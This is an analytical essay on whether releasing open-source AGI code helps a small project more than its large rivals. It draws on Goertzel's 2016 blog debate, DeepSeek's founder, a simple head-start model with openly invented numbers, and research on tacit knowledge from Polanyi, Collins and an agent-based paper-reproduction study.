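# Publishing AI Research Code: Does It Help a Small AGI Project or Its Large Rivals?

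## The claim, its critics and what a code release contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could handle the broad range of problems that people handle, including problems its builders never prepared it for. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading number plates.

Large companies spend far more on the pursuit of AGI than anyone else. Some small research groups also pursue it, with a fraction of the staff, money and computing power, and some of these publish their systems' working source code under licences that let anyone run and change it. One of several reasons they do this is a strategic belief that publication speeds up the small project more than it helps a large company. Outsiders contribute work that the project could not pay for, the argument goes, while a company that downloads the code still lacks engineering knowledge that nobody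 wrote down. Critics answer that a company with thousands of engineers will learn whatever it needs and then overtake the small project, and that everyone else gets the capability as well.

### An exchange in March 2016

The clearest early form of the dispute appeared on the blog of Ben Goertzel, who had co-founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog in 2008. Early in 2016, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues called for AI development to be as open as possible in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, and asked readers to sign a petition. Some readers objected that it was reckless to give the general public AGI designs and code. Others thought big companies would dominate AGI anyway, because it is so profitable that they will buy any small group with a real innovation. Goertzel (2016) addressed both complaints in *Transparent AGI*, posted on 20 March.

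On buying, he answered that some people are too rich to need the money, and others, including his OpenCog colleagues, are too "crazy / idealistic" to take it. If people like that got far enough to start an open movement, and it grew fast enough, he said, it might beat the big technology companies. He offered Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can read and change, as an inexact precedent.

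Goertzel's answer to the complaint about danger depends on what kind of design AGI turns out to be. It might be fairly small and simple, so that anyone who "knows the trick" gets far better performance than anything before it. Goertzel granted that there is then a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, at least if one trusts the people who hold it. Or AGI might be a large combination of software components that do different jobs in different ways, with general intelligence emerging from the whole. Most of his argument assumes this second kind of design, for which he thought secrecy would achieve much less.

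One reason is that a system that takes years of small improvements will leak even if a company builds it, because employees change jobs and companies are not very good at keeping secrets for long. Goertzel also makes this point in *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc*, and adds that a fast project would need too many resources to stay hidden. His other reason is that a large, mixed system gives a large, mixed community plenty to do. Many of its parts matter to no company's business, and no company can afford first-rate teams for every peripheral part, but an academic group or a few devoted programmers might look after them very well. He compared the work to writing the core of an operating system, which open-source communities have done well, rather than to polishing a user interface, which commercial firms have usually done better.

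The leakage argument is weaker support for publishing than it first looks. An employee who leaves a company takes along an understanding of the system, which is more useful than a copy of the files. A complex system may therefore leak from a big laboratory even if a stranger could do little with the code alone. The choice between a trick and a combination may also be incomplete. The language models that dominate the field in 2026 rest on a basic design that has been public for years, and the leading companies owe much of their lead to data, computing power and detailed engineering. Secrecy about the central idea would have made little difference, and perhaps openness about it made little difference either.

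A commenter named Giulio, who signed the petition anyway, called the argument naive. He was willing to suppose that one or two "mad scientists in a garage" make the conceptual breakthrough and refuse every offer from Google, Facebook or IBM. But he argued that a working system takes a great many scientists, engineers, hardware specialists and managers, whom the inventors cannot afford. He expected the inventors, as idealists who dislike secrecy, to publish their research, probably with helpful notes. The companies would then copy it and make it operational without needing to buy anyone.

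Goertzel suggested in reply that if OpenCog made a breakthrough, it could use the evidence to get all the programmers and machines it wanted. Google is rich, he wrote, but no richer than various national governments, and he had already discussed AGI in person with one national leader. He agreed that big companies would try to copy the result, but expected this to lead to a competition among several well-funded groups, including the one that made the discovery. He conceded that Giulio's scenario was possible if the inventors failed to raise substantial funds, but he did not think it the most likely outcome.

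Other readers criticised the funding step. One objected that people rarely recognise a breakthrough until they see a spectacular demonstration, which itself takes money and staff. Goertzel's own FAQ partly supports this. In it, he estimated that an impressive early prototype, a sort of robot toddler, would need a few million dollars and three to five years before further funding became easy. Another reader asked why a government would pay for open development when competing governments could copy the results for free, and doubted that more programmers and machines were what AGI research needed. A third saw the game of Go as a recent case in which a company that already had expertise and hardware took the last step.

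The disagreement seems to depend on timing, which nobody in the exchange asked about. Goertzel's reply works if the inventors can raise money and hire people before a large company has understood the published system and built on it. They have a decent chance if the company needs three years to understand the system, but if it needs only three months, Giulio is probably right, however generous the governments are.

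### Who claimed that the code is not enough

Unwritten knowledge would matter most here, but Goertzel did not appeal to it. He wrote that complex systems leak and that communities improve them. He did not claim, in his post or his reply to Giulio, that a large company would be unable to use OpenCog's code without OpenCog's people. A different commenter made the argument about unwritten knowledge below the post, in answer to the worry that a few very clever people would take the inventors' ideas and give them nothing. This commenter argued that ideas cannot be used properly without the context in which they grew up, and that the inventor is that context, so anyone who wants to earn money from an idea will want its inventor too.

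That is more reassuring for the inventor than for the project. If only a few people have the missing knowledge, a company can offer them jobs, and the defence then depends on Goertzel's hope that idealists will refuse.

He came closest to the point four years earlier, when discussing a different kind of adversary. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) asked why terrorist groups make so little use of dangerous technologies that anyone can read about. They answered that the people who join such groups can seldom turn public knowledge into working systems, but admitted that they could not estimate how strong this effect is. It gives no protection against a large AI company, which employs people with those skills.

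Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made the claim himself in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that names AGI as its goal and publishes its models for anyone to download. The interviewer asked whether others would quickly copy multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that cuts the memory a model needs to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Liang answered that secrecy protects a company only temporarily in the face of disruptive technology, and that DeepSeek places its value in its team, whose members build up know-how and a culture capable of innovation. He later said that technology has no secrets but that "replication requires time and cost". The design is a small example of this, since a team spent months getting it to work after one young researcher had the idea.

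In 2026 a transcript of a long talk to investors, dated 20 May and attributed to DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, spread in China. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and speech-recognition software produced the text, according to Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), so the details deserve some caution. According to iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang told the investors that he was not worried about competitors running DeepSeek's models. He said that small start-ups may lack the resources and the will for frontier research, while large companies may have the resources but suffer from organisational difficulties. He thought openness suited a company of DeepSeek's size, between the two.

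Another part of the talk points the other way. In the translation in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an investor asks how many teams can reproduce DeepSeek's models well. Liang gives no number, but says that shortages of AI talent pass within two or three years because so many people train for the work, and that time and cost are what separate model companies. Together with the interview, this amounts to a claim that openness does DeepSeek little harm for now. The claim is fairly modest, since the know-how only delays rivals, and the delay shrinks as the industry learns.

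DeepSeek is also a poor example for small projects. It had a hedge fund behind it from the start, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* puts its valuation after its first outside funding at roughly US$52 billion. A group of ten researchers might have the same kind of unwritten knowledge but lack comparable resources to use the extra time it gives them.

### The case for openness that does not need the small project to win

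Bill Hibbard, the co-author of the 2016 article, had argued for open AI for years on grounds that have little to do with competition. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008, he argued that whoever designs a superhuman AI, or controls the resources for it, acts as an agent for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. They will be intensely tempted to serve their own interests, and the standard remedy for corruption is to let people see what their agents are doing. An open design also lets many people search for errors, which mattered to Hibbard because he doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would remain friendly as it evolved. He also expected openness to make the politics of AI more cooperative, and cited his experience with his own open-source visualisation software, whose users were more generous than he had feared. He called that evidence anecdotal,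 and it came from a project that had no competitors racing to build the same thing.

Hibbard knew the objection that open code would help malicious or incompetent people. He answered that benign and competent people must outcompete them, and that democratic governments, which control more technological resources than any other institution, would win a race that starts from an open design. If he was right, a government would win that race rather than a small project.

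By 2016 Hibbard had moved further towards Giulio's premises. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), he expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. Their systems would then earn money to buy more intelligence, and late or weak entrants would fall further behind. He concluded that a few large AIs would shape the world people live in, and that this was a reason to demand openness from whoever builds them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard acknowledges that many will object to the loss of competitive advantage. He does not dispute the loss, but says the stakes for humanity outweigh it.

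The Thousand Brains Project, which builds a learning system called Monty based on ideas about how the brain works, gives similar reasons today. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay writes that no single well-meaning group could keep such a powerful technology under control, and that wide access makes it easier to find bugs and build defences. The project publishes its research meetings well ahead of the software so that academia and industry can use the ideas, which it would be unlikely to do if it feared being overtaken. A forum member replied that earlier open releases, from face recognition to language models, had mostly served those with the most resources, and that robotics would be worse because ordinary people can rent a server but not a production line. Clay agreed that many applications of Monty would need robots that not everyone can get.

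Victoria Krakovna, an early critic of the petition, thought it conflated transparency with open-sourcing. In the discussion under Hibbard's *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), she wrote that she considered it very important to be transparent about what AI is for and how it works, but that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if laypeople got hold of buggy code. Her distinction is useful beyond safety, because a project can explain its system in detail and still withhold the parts that let others run it.

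### What a project can release

"Open" can mean several things. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient, from models that only their developer can use to models that anyone can download under various licences. Outsiders can also do much more with some parts of a release than with others.

| Part | What a stranger can do with it | What the stranger still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper: a description of the idea and the results | Judge the idea and try to build the system from scratch | The code, and most of the small decisions behind the results |
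| Code: the working programs | Run, inspect and change the system, or start a training run | The reasons for the design and, for a system that learns, the trained result |
| Weights: a trained model's numerical parameters | Run the finished model and adapt it with further training | A way to produce the next model |
| Data: the material the system learned from | Look for errors and gaps, or train a different model on it | The settings and order in which the authors used it |
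| Training recipe: the data, settings, order of steps and corrections | Produce the model again and vary one step at a time | The computing power for the run, and a sense of what to change |
| Logs: records of runs, including failures and restarts | Compare a new run with the authors' runs and avoid known dead ends | The judgement behind what the authors tried next |

Logs come closest to capturing the knowledge that usually goes unwritten, since papers seldom report failed runs. A project that publishes only its code may therefore be withholding more than it realizes. Publishing everything, including careful notes on what went wrong, spares a rival much of the trial and error that would have slowed it down.

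Most developers release much less than that, usually the finished model without the method used to make it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Mozilla itself uses "open" to mean only that the weights are available for download. The same report also describes a complete release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model and published the weights, the data and the training code.

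The best-known open models are therefore poor evidence about code releases. DeepSeek's record can show what happens when a company releases weights and detailed papers, but a small project that publishes its entire working system is releasing something different, and possibly more.

### Two kinds of project and the computing power they need

A group that builds its own architecture is in a different position from one that trains language models, because much of its system's design is in the code itself. OpenCog and Monty are such systems, as are OpenNARS, MicroPsi and AERA, which Goertzel listed among the open AGI projects of the time. Clay says that the Thousand Brains Project publishes all of its source code and training data, and that Monty does not need prohibitive amounts of money or computing power. A volunteer with an ordinary budget can run the whole system, change a component and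 see whether it improves. A company can do the same, but as long as the system gains little from bigger machines, the company's data centres give it no great advantage, and understanding the design matters more.

That could change abruptly if somebody found that the architecture improves steadily with more computing power. The company could then apply a thousand times as much within weeks, and the volunteers could not keep up. Hibbard expects the first human-level AI to need resources that only a few institutions have. If he is right, every successful project will eventually reach this point.

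With language models, the projects already exist. The training code for a large model is of limited use to someone who cannot afford the training run, so most outsiders can help only with peripheral work, while a large company can use the entire release immediately. A free architecture does not close the gap either. In July 2024, when most Chinese companies were copying the design of Llama, Meta's openly available model, Liang estimated that the best Chinese work still needed about four times the computing power of the best international work for the same result. He attributed half of that to model structure and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. He was comparing Chinese work with that of companies that keep their methods secret, so the figure reflects deliberate secrecy as well as knowledge that is hard to write down.

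According to Huxiu's summary of the 2026 transcript, DeepSeek then had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, an order of magnitude less than the American leaders. Liang attributed even the difference in talent to this shortage, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. If he is right, a small project with less computing power would also gain know-how more slowly, since people acquire unwritten knowledge by trying things.

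### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about publishing code often answer different questions: whether the project gains ground on its large rivals, whether it reaches AGI first, and whether the field as a whole reaches AGI sooner.

Invented numbers show how the answers can differ. Suppose a small project working in private would need twenty years to reach AGI, and a large company working separately would need fifteen. The project publishes its code. Outside contributors cut its time to twelve years, while the company learns from the code and now needs ten. The project is now two years behind instead of five, but it still loses. AGI also arrives five years earlier, which is good or bad depending on whether anyone has worked out how to make it safe.

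Goertzel hopes that an open movement may reach AGI before the big companies do, but Giulio denies this. Liang's remarks about his team mostly concern whether DeepSeek can keep its position after publishing. Hibbard's case hardly depends on either question, because he wants the eventual winner to be open, whoever it is. Krakovna's worry would remain even if the small project won easily, because everyone would already have its code.

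Now suppose the company finds the code harder to use and needs thirteen years instead of ten. The project still takes twelve, so it arrives first by a year, and the field arrives three years sooner rather than five. The two cases differ only in how much the company could take from the code.

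## How to compare the project's gain with the rival's gain

Simple arithmetic can convert what a company takes from published code into months, which can then be compared with the help the project gets back. The model below was made up for this comparison and uses invented round numbers, so it can show which quantities matter most, but not how large they are in any real case.

### How long the project stays ahead

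Suppose a small project has a working system and releases the code at month 0. It goes on improving the system at a steady pace, so after t months it has made t months' worth of progress. A large company downloads the code but cannot improve on it until it understands the system, which takes a months. This is the absorption time. From then on the company works R times as fast as the project. After t months it has spent t − a months improving the system and has made R(t − a) months' worth of progress, measured in the project's months. It draws level when

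R(t − a) = t

and solving for t gives the project's head start:

t = aR / (R − 1)

With R = 3 and a = 18, the head start lasts 27 months. By then the project has worked for 27 months and the company has worked for nine months at three times the speed, so both have done the same amount of work.

A faster company shortens the head start, but never below the 18 months of absorption. If the company works ten times as fast as the project, the head start is still 20 months. Doubling the absorption time doubles the head start. If R is 1 or less, the company never overtakes the project, because it starts later and works no faster.

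Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds the same threshold in a model of two rival countries, although there the leader has more resources. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, yet it needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The follower can get close by copying, but it needs its own research to overtake. The leader therefore keeps its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

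R compares the two sides' progress, not their budgets. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of research. A company with nine times the project's computing power, and no other advantage, would then have an R of 3.

### What publishing has to earn back

The 27-month head start has to be compared with the one the project would have had without publishing its code. Suppose the company can see what the system does but has to build its own version from a description. If that takes 24 months, the same formula gives a head start of 36 months, so publishing shortens the head start by nine months.

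In return, outsiders help. Let g be the fraction by which publication speeds up the project, so that g = 0.5 means it gets half as much again done each month. The company's relative speed falls from R to R/(1 + g), and the head start becomes aR / (R − 1 − g). The project breaks even when this equals the 36 months it would have had in secret:

54 / (2 − g) = 36, so g = 0.5

Publication must make the project 50 per cent faster just to keep the head start it would have had without publishing. The code saves the company six months, in which it can do as much work as the project does in 18. The project has 36 months to make up those 18 months of work, so it must do 50 per cent more work each month.

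| Case (R = 3) | Months to reimplement | Months to absorb the code | Head start in secret | Head start after publishing, with no outside help | Speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code saves the company a little time | 24 | 18 | 36 months | 27 months | 50% |
| Code saves the company a lot of time | 24 | 6 | 36 months | 9 months | 150% |
| AI agents shorten both tasks equally | 8 | 6 | 12 months | 9 months | 50% |

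If the company can absorb the code in six months, the project has to become two and a half times as fast to break even, which would be hard for volunteers. If AI agents speed up reimplementation and absorption by the same factor, the break-even stays at 50 per cent, but the head start shrinks to 12 months whether or not the project publishes. If the code helps agents more than a description does, the break-even also rises.

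The general rule is g = (R − 1) × (1 − absorption time / reimplementation time). Publishing helps the small project more than the rival when the project gains a lot of speed and the code saves the rival little time over reimplementation. This condition is harder to meet against a faster rival. With an absorption time of 18 months and a reimplementation time of 24 months, as before, the project needs a speed-up of only 12.5 per cent against a company that works one and a half times as fast, but 225 per cent against one that works ten times as fast.

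Outside help also has to arrive in time. If contributors need a year to become useful, the 50 per cent in the table's top row becomes 75 per cent. In the bottom row, their help comes too late because the company overtakes the project in month 9.

### How long secrecy would last

The result is very sensitive to the reimplementation time, and the broadest data on reimplementation time are old and don't cover AI. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70 per cent of the innovator's time and 65 per cent of its cost. At that ratio, a reimplementation time of 24 months corresponds to a system that took the project about 34 months to build. But for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time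 or more than 100 per cent. Where imitation cost as much as the original work, the innovator often had know-how that its patents did not disclose.

For a system that took 34 months, 40 per cent is about 14 months. A company that can reimplement the system in 14 months has no use for code that takes 18 months to absorb, so the project loses nothing by releasing it. If reimplementation takes the full 34 months, the required speed-up rises to 94 per cent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the same two routes in a model of open-weight releases. After a release, an actor gains the capability when it has learned to use the release or has obtained a substitute, whichever comes first.

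Leaks also limit how long code stays secret. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) cites another Mansfield study, of 100 American firms, which found that the details of a new product or process generally leak within about a year. Suppose the project's code leaked after 12 months. A company that can absorb it in six months would be ready in month 18 instead of month 24, and the required speed-up would fall from 150 to 133 per cent. A company that needs 18 months to absorb it would gain nothing, because it would finish its own version first. Goertzel was probably right that complex systems leak, but on these numbers leaks do little to strengthen the case for publishing.

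A project that hides even its results might stay ahead longer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a lag, and finds that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If the company learned of the project's results only after a year, it would finish its own version in month 36, and publishing would have to double the project's speed to break even. Few small projects can hide their results for that long, though, because they need to show investors something.

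### Staying ahead longer or finishing first

The break-even speed-ups so far are based on months in the lead. But a race to AGI ends at a certain amount of progress, not on a certain date, so the project needs a smaller speed-up to break even. With 18 months to absorb, 24 to reimplement and a 20 per cent speed-up for the project, the company overtakes in month 30, six months sooner than under secrecy. By then the project has done 36 months' worth of work at its old speed, as much as it would have done in secret before the company passed it. If all that matters is who finishes first, 20 per cent is therefore enough to break even. With six months to absorb, the break-even speed-up is 100 per cent instead of 150.

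In a long race, the difference in speed between the project and the company almost entirely determines who wins, and the few months that the published code saves the company hardly matter. Suppose AGI would take the project 240 months, or twenty years, at its current speed. If the project keeps its system secret, the company needs 24 months to reimplement it and 80 months to do the rest, so the company wins by more than eleven years. If the project publishes, the company finishes in 98 months instead of 104, and the project would have to become about 145 per cent faster to match it. That is a very large speed-up, but the project could not have won by keeping its system secret.

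A small project that is far from its goal and much slower than its rivals has little to lose by publishing, at least in the race itself, because secrecy only delays being overtaken. This may be the best case for Goertzel's hope. Secrecy matters much more to a project that is nearly finished, because delaying its rivals by a few months could let it finish first.

### When the rival gets the improvements too

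The break-even also assumes that only the project benefits from outside help, but contributors' work on an open project is usually public too.

Harhoff and colleagues model firms that invent something for their own use. The inventor can keep the invention secret, or reveal it so that a manufacturer improves it and sells the improved version to everyone, including the inventor's rival. Suppose the secret version is worth 100 to the inventor, the improved version is worth 200, and adopting the improved version costs 25. Revealing then gains the inventor 75, before counting the rival's gain. If they compete so closely that the inventor loses whatever the rival gains from the invention, revealing leaves the inventor better off only if the rival benefits less than 37.5 per cent as much as the inventor does. The rival must also benefit more than 25 per cent as much, or it will not buy the improved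 version and the manufacturer will not make it. If a direct competitor would benefit equally, revealing never leaves the inventor better off in this model, however large the improvement.

Two groups striving for the same general-purpose system come close to that extreme. Several of the paper's examples of successful revealing involve groups with little commercial rivalry, such as libraries that serve different readers. IBM did have competitors when it developed a way to make chips with copper connections, and it revealed the process so that suppliers would build the equipment. But it did so after a delay, and one researcher cited in the paper argued that sharing was feasible only once IBM had established itself as the leader. An unusual architecture may be safer to reveal than the copper process was, if it fits badly with what the large companies already have.

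The same problem appears in the head-start model if the project keeps publishing. Suppose the company adopts every later release 18 months after it appears, and none of it duplicates the company's own work. If the project gets no outside help, the company overtakes it in month 24 instead of month 27. To get back to 36 months, the project would have to become three times as fast, because the company also receives most of what the contributors add. Even a company that works half as fast as the project would overtake it after 54 months, since it has the project's work as well as its own.

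Gan's model does not allow this, because the follower learns less and less as it catches up, and nothing once it is ahead. Which version is more accurate depends on whether the company's work repeats the project's or adds something different. Separate teams usually do some of both, and merging two versions of a complex system that have diverged is hard, so the 24 months are probably too pessimistic. Delaying later releases would also weaken the effect.

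### What the model leaves out

There is usually more than one rival, which mostly counts against publishing. The head start ends when the fastest rival overtakes the project, and a release may bring in companies that would never have reimplemented the system themselves. If one of these works five times as fast as the project and also needs 18 months to absorb the code, it overtakes in month 22 or 23, and the speed-up the project needs to restore the 36-month head start rises from 50 to 150 per cent. But having several capable rivals also makes secrecy less useful, because one of them may soon find the same idea anyway. Commey shows how much sooner even a single actor can reach a capability by pursuing independent routes to it. If one route takes 24 months on average and another takes 48, the first to succeed takes only 16 on average.

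The rivals' own decisions about openness complicate the comparison further. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a winner-takes-all race in which each player decides whether to publish and, in one version, how much. They show that determining whether a non-trivial stable combination of all-or-nothing choices exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

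Rivals' improvements may flow back to the project, which favours publishing. If the company publishes its own changes, or the licence obliges it to, the project can build on them and stay close behind even after the company overtakes it. Some evidence suggests that openness speeds up progress for everybody. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) counts about 2.3 times as many new records in phases of competitions when entrants could see the leading solutions as in phases when they could not. However, this figure cannot be used as g, because it includes records set by anyone, and a large company might have set most of them.

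Some rivals ignore the work until they see a demonstration, as one of Goertzel's commenters expected, and this also favours publishing. Suppose the company ignores the work until month 24, whether or not the code is public. It then needs until month 42 to absorb the code or month 48 to reimplement the system, and the required speed-up falls from 50 to 25 per cent. But potential contributors may ignore the work for the same reasons, in which case the project will not get even a 25 per cent speed-up.

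Funding can change R in either direction. If a published breakthrough attracts money, as Goertzel expected, and the project uses it to double its speed, g is 1 and the head start grows to 54 months, compared with 36 under secrecy. This gain doesn't count in favor of publication if the project could have raised the same money by showing its system to investors privately. If, on the other hand, the code convinces the company's managers that the approach works and they double its effort, R rises from 3 to 6, and the project would have to become three times as fast to stay ahead for as long as it would have in secret.

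## What a rival cannot learn from the code

In the head-start model, a project stays ahead much longer if a company needs 18 months to absorb its code than if the company needs six. People who expect the longer figure are usually thinking of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge needed to make a system work but missing from its papers and code. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. One of the first studies of tacit knowledge in practice followed physicists trying to build a laser.

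### Things people know but cannot tell

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives riding a bicycle as an example. People can ride without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and some ride well while believing a wrong explanation. According to Polanyi, a rider attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular movements to carry it out. A rider who concentrates on the movements rides worse.

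He did not think such knowledge was entirely out of reach. Studies of people's movements can identify some of the separate acts in a skill, which helps in training. But someone who has practised every fragment still has to discover the knack of putting them together. Teaching leaves a similar gap, and pupils discover what the teacher could not tell them by bridging it through their own effort.

Polanyi's medical example is closer to AI research. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who hasn't learned to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, an engineer watching the error fall during a training run may sense that something is wrong well before working out what it is.

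*Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) reports that Polanyi co-owned several patents and wrote that even making cloth or steel depends on know-how that nobody can fully specify. But it also quotes him as saying that every part of a machine has a specifiable reason. Even a complete physical and chemical description of the machine leaves those reasons out. Similarly, source code records exactly what a program does but often omits why the programmer chose to do it that way. Much of what a rival cannot find in the code is therefore missing only because nobody wrote it down, which is a weaker barrier than a skill that nobody can describe.

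### Laboratories that had only the description

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, had its first version running in early 1968 and announced it two years later. The device was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler type of TEA laser could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

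Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who did build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and both failed.

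Often the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be extremely precise. One group that received the equations could not do the machining at all. But another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case. One of the builders told him he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

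However, scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge deliberately. A member of Origin said that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer anything the visitors hadn't asked about. Collins's result therefore reflects both what people could not explain and what they preferred not to share. A project that sincerely tries to be open would not withhold knowledge in this way, so it should expect its rivals to face less delay than these laboratories did.

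The laser builders also worried about large rivals. A scientist at a small laboratory told Collins that people with more facilities might pick up its ideas and "go ahead faster". The most helpful laboratory in Britain was a government defence establishment that was well ahead of the universities and had little to fear from them. IBM likewise revealed its copper process once it led the field, but a small AGI project is in the opposite position.

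One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up without knowing why. Software is easier to copy, because a company that downloads a complete program certainly has an exact copy and can usually get it running within days. Its engineers run into difficulty when they try to improve the program, because they then need to know which parts matter. Collins warned that a new, experimental field was probably an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge.

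### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, and a test on 40 papers

Collins later decided that the term "tacit knowledge" covered several different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, he separates it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

According to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Researchers may leave out of a machine-learning paper how they adapted a component from an earlier system, because they assume readers know that system. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Machine learning has no exact equivalent, but an engineer's ability to sense trouble in a training curve is similar. Collective tacit knowledge depends on taking part in a community and sharing its judgement. One example is knowing which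 comparisons other researchers will accept as fair, which changes with the context and is hard to reduce to rules.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, turned the three kinds into a formal definition for AI agents that rebuild a system from its paper. They treat the task as a set of decisions, such as how to clean the data or how long to train. They then ask how much material an agent needs before it can get each decision right, and add the material in stages:

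- R₀: the paper itself
- R₁: R₀, plus the papers and code of the work it cites
- R₂: R₁, plus the results and error messages from running the attempted reproduction
- R₃: R₂, plus papers and code from the wider community, with the results of running those too

If R ⊢ φ means that the agent can settle decision φ correctly with the material R, the tacit knowledge in a paper is

K = {φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

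or, in words, every decision that the paper alone leaves open and the full material settles. Li and colleagues call a decision relational if the cited code is enough to settle it, somatic if it takes trial runs, and collective if it takes the practice of the wider community.

This definition is narrower than Polanyi's idea because it excludes any decision that no amount of code and experiment would settle. It also depends on the agent, so the same decision can be tacit for a weak model and obvious to a stronger one. A program can extract what Li and colleagues call collective knowledge and write it down as rules, so by Collins's standards that knowledge may be relational instead.

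For the test, they built an agent called PaperRepro and gave it 40 papers dated January 2025 or later, on recommendation systems, time series and learning from graphs. The agent could adapt code from cited work, run and debug its own attempts, and consult rules it had drawn from 191 other papers. The researchers then compared each rebuilt system's performance with that of the official code, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the higher score. The gap averaged 10.04 per cent, ranging from 3.27 per cent for long-term forecasting to 25.44 per cent for detecting anomalies in time series. The best earlier agent, running on the same language model, had an average gap of about 35 per cent.

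Trial runs mattered most. On recommendation and time-series tasks, the full agent had a gap of about 10 per cent. Without feedback from running its code, the gap was about 50 per cent, partly because a program that does not run counts as a complete failure. Removing the community's rules raised the gap to between 37 and 39 per cent, and removing the detailed analysis of cited code raised it to between 22 and 25 per cent. So anyone with a computer and time for trial runs could recover much of what these papers omitted.

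While debugging, the agent could compare its score with the one in the paper, so it knew when something was still wrong. A company reproducing a published result can do the same, but a company trying to go beyond that result has no target score and must judge whether a disappointing score means a bad idea or a bug. The agent's tasks were also small compared with training a large language model or running a complete AGI architecture.

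The 10.04 per cent gap measures what papers leave out, even after an agent has searched all the related material. With the official code, the same data and the right settings, little of the gap should remain beyond random variation, so the figure does not measure what a company lacks once the project has published its code. The experiment therefore gives a reason to think that code is valuable to a rival, at least where papers are vague.

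In the head-start model, tacit knowledge favours publication only if the code does not contain it. Suppose a company works three times as fast as the project and could reimplement the system in 12 months or absorb the published code in six. For publishing to break even, outside help would have to make the project 100 per cent faster. Suppose the system also depends on tacit knowledge that takes the company 12 months to work out. If the code does not contain that knowledge, both routes take 12 months longer, and the required speed-up falls to 50 per cent. If the code does contain it, only reimplementation takes longer, and the required speed-up rises to 150 per cent.

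The common argument about unwritten knowledge is therefore incomplete. A project may be right that outsiders could never rebuild its system from the papers, but if the code supplies most of what the papers leave out, that is a reason to keep the code private.

### What is still missing after the release

Even well-written code leaves out much of what its authors learned. The examples in the table are invented.

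| Missing from the code | Example | How a company could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | A memory mechanism that the project tried for four months and then removed | Repeat the attempts, or hire someone who was there |
| Reasons for settings | A threshold that looks arbitrary but prevents a rare failure | Change one setting at a time and compare the runs |
| Data preparation | Files that the team threw out by hand | Train on other data and trace the errors |
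| Cluster operation | When to stop a failing run, and which saved copy to restart from | Rely on its own operations staff |
| Judgement about results | A kind of improvement that usually vanishes on a second run | Repeat runs many times, or learn from the project's members |

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, contains good examples of what a rival cannot learn from code. Meta trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months, and published the code and the logbook in 2022. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. The training error also rose sharply several times. The engineers usually recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Partway through, they tried a simpler optimisation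 method, but progress stalled and they switched back.

Another team could have started a similar run from the code alone, but would probably have met many of the same problems without knowing what to do about them. With the logbook, it could have skipped the failed change of method and recognised some of the warning signs. It would still have had to decide whether its own run was failing in the same way, the kind of judgment that Polanyi's medical students had to learn at the bedside.

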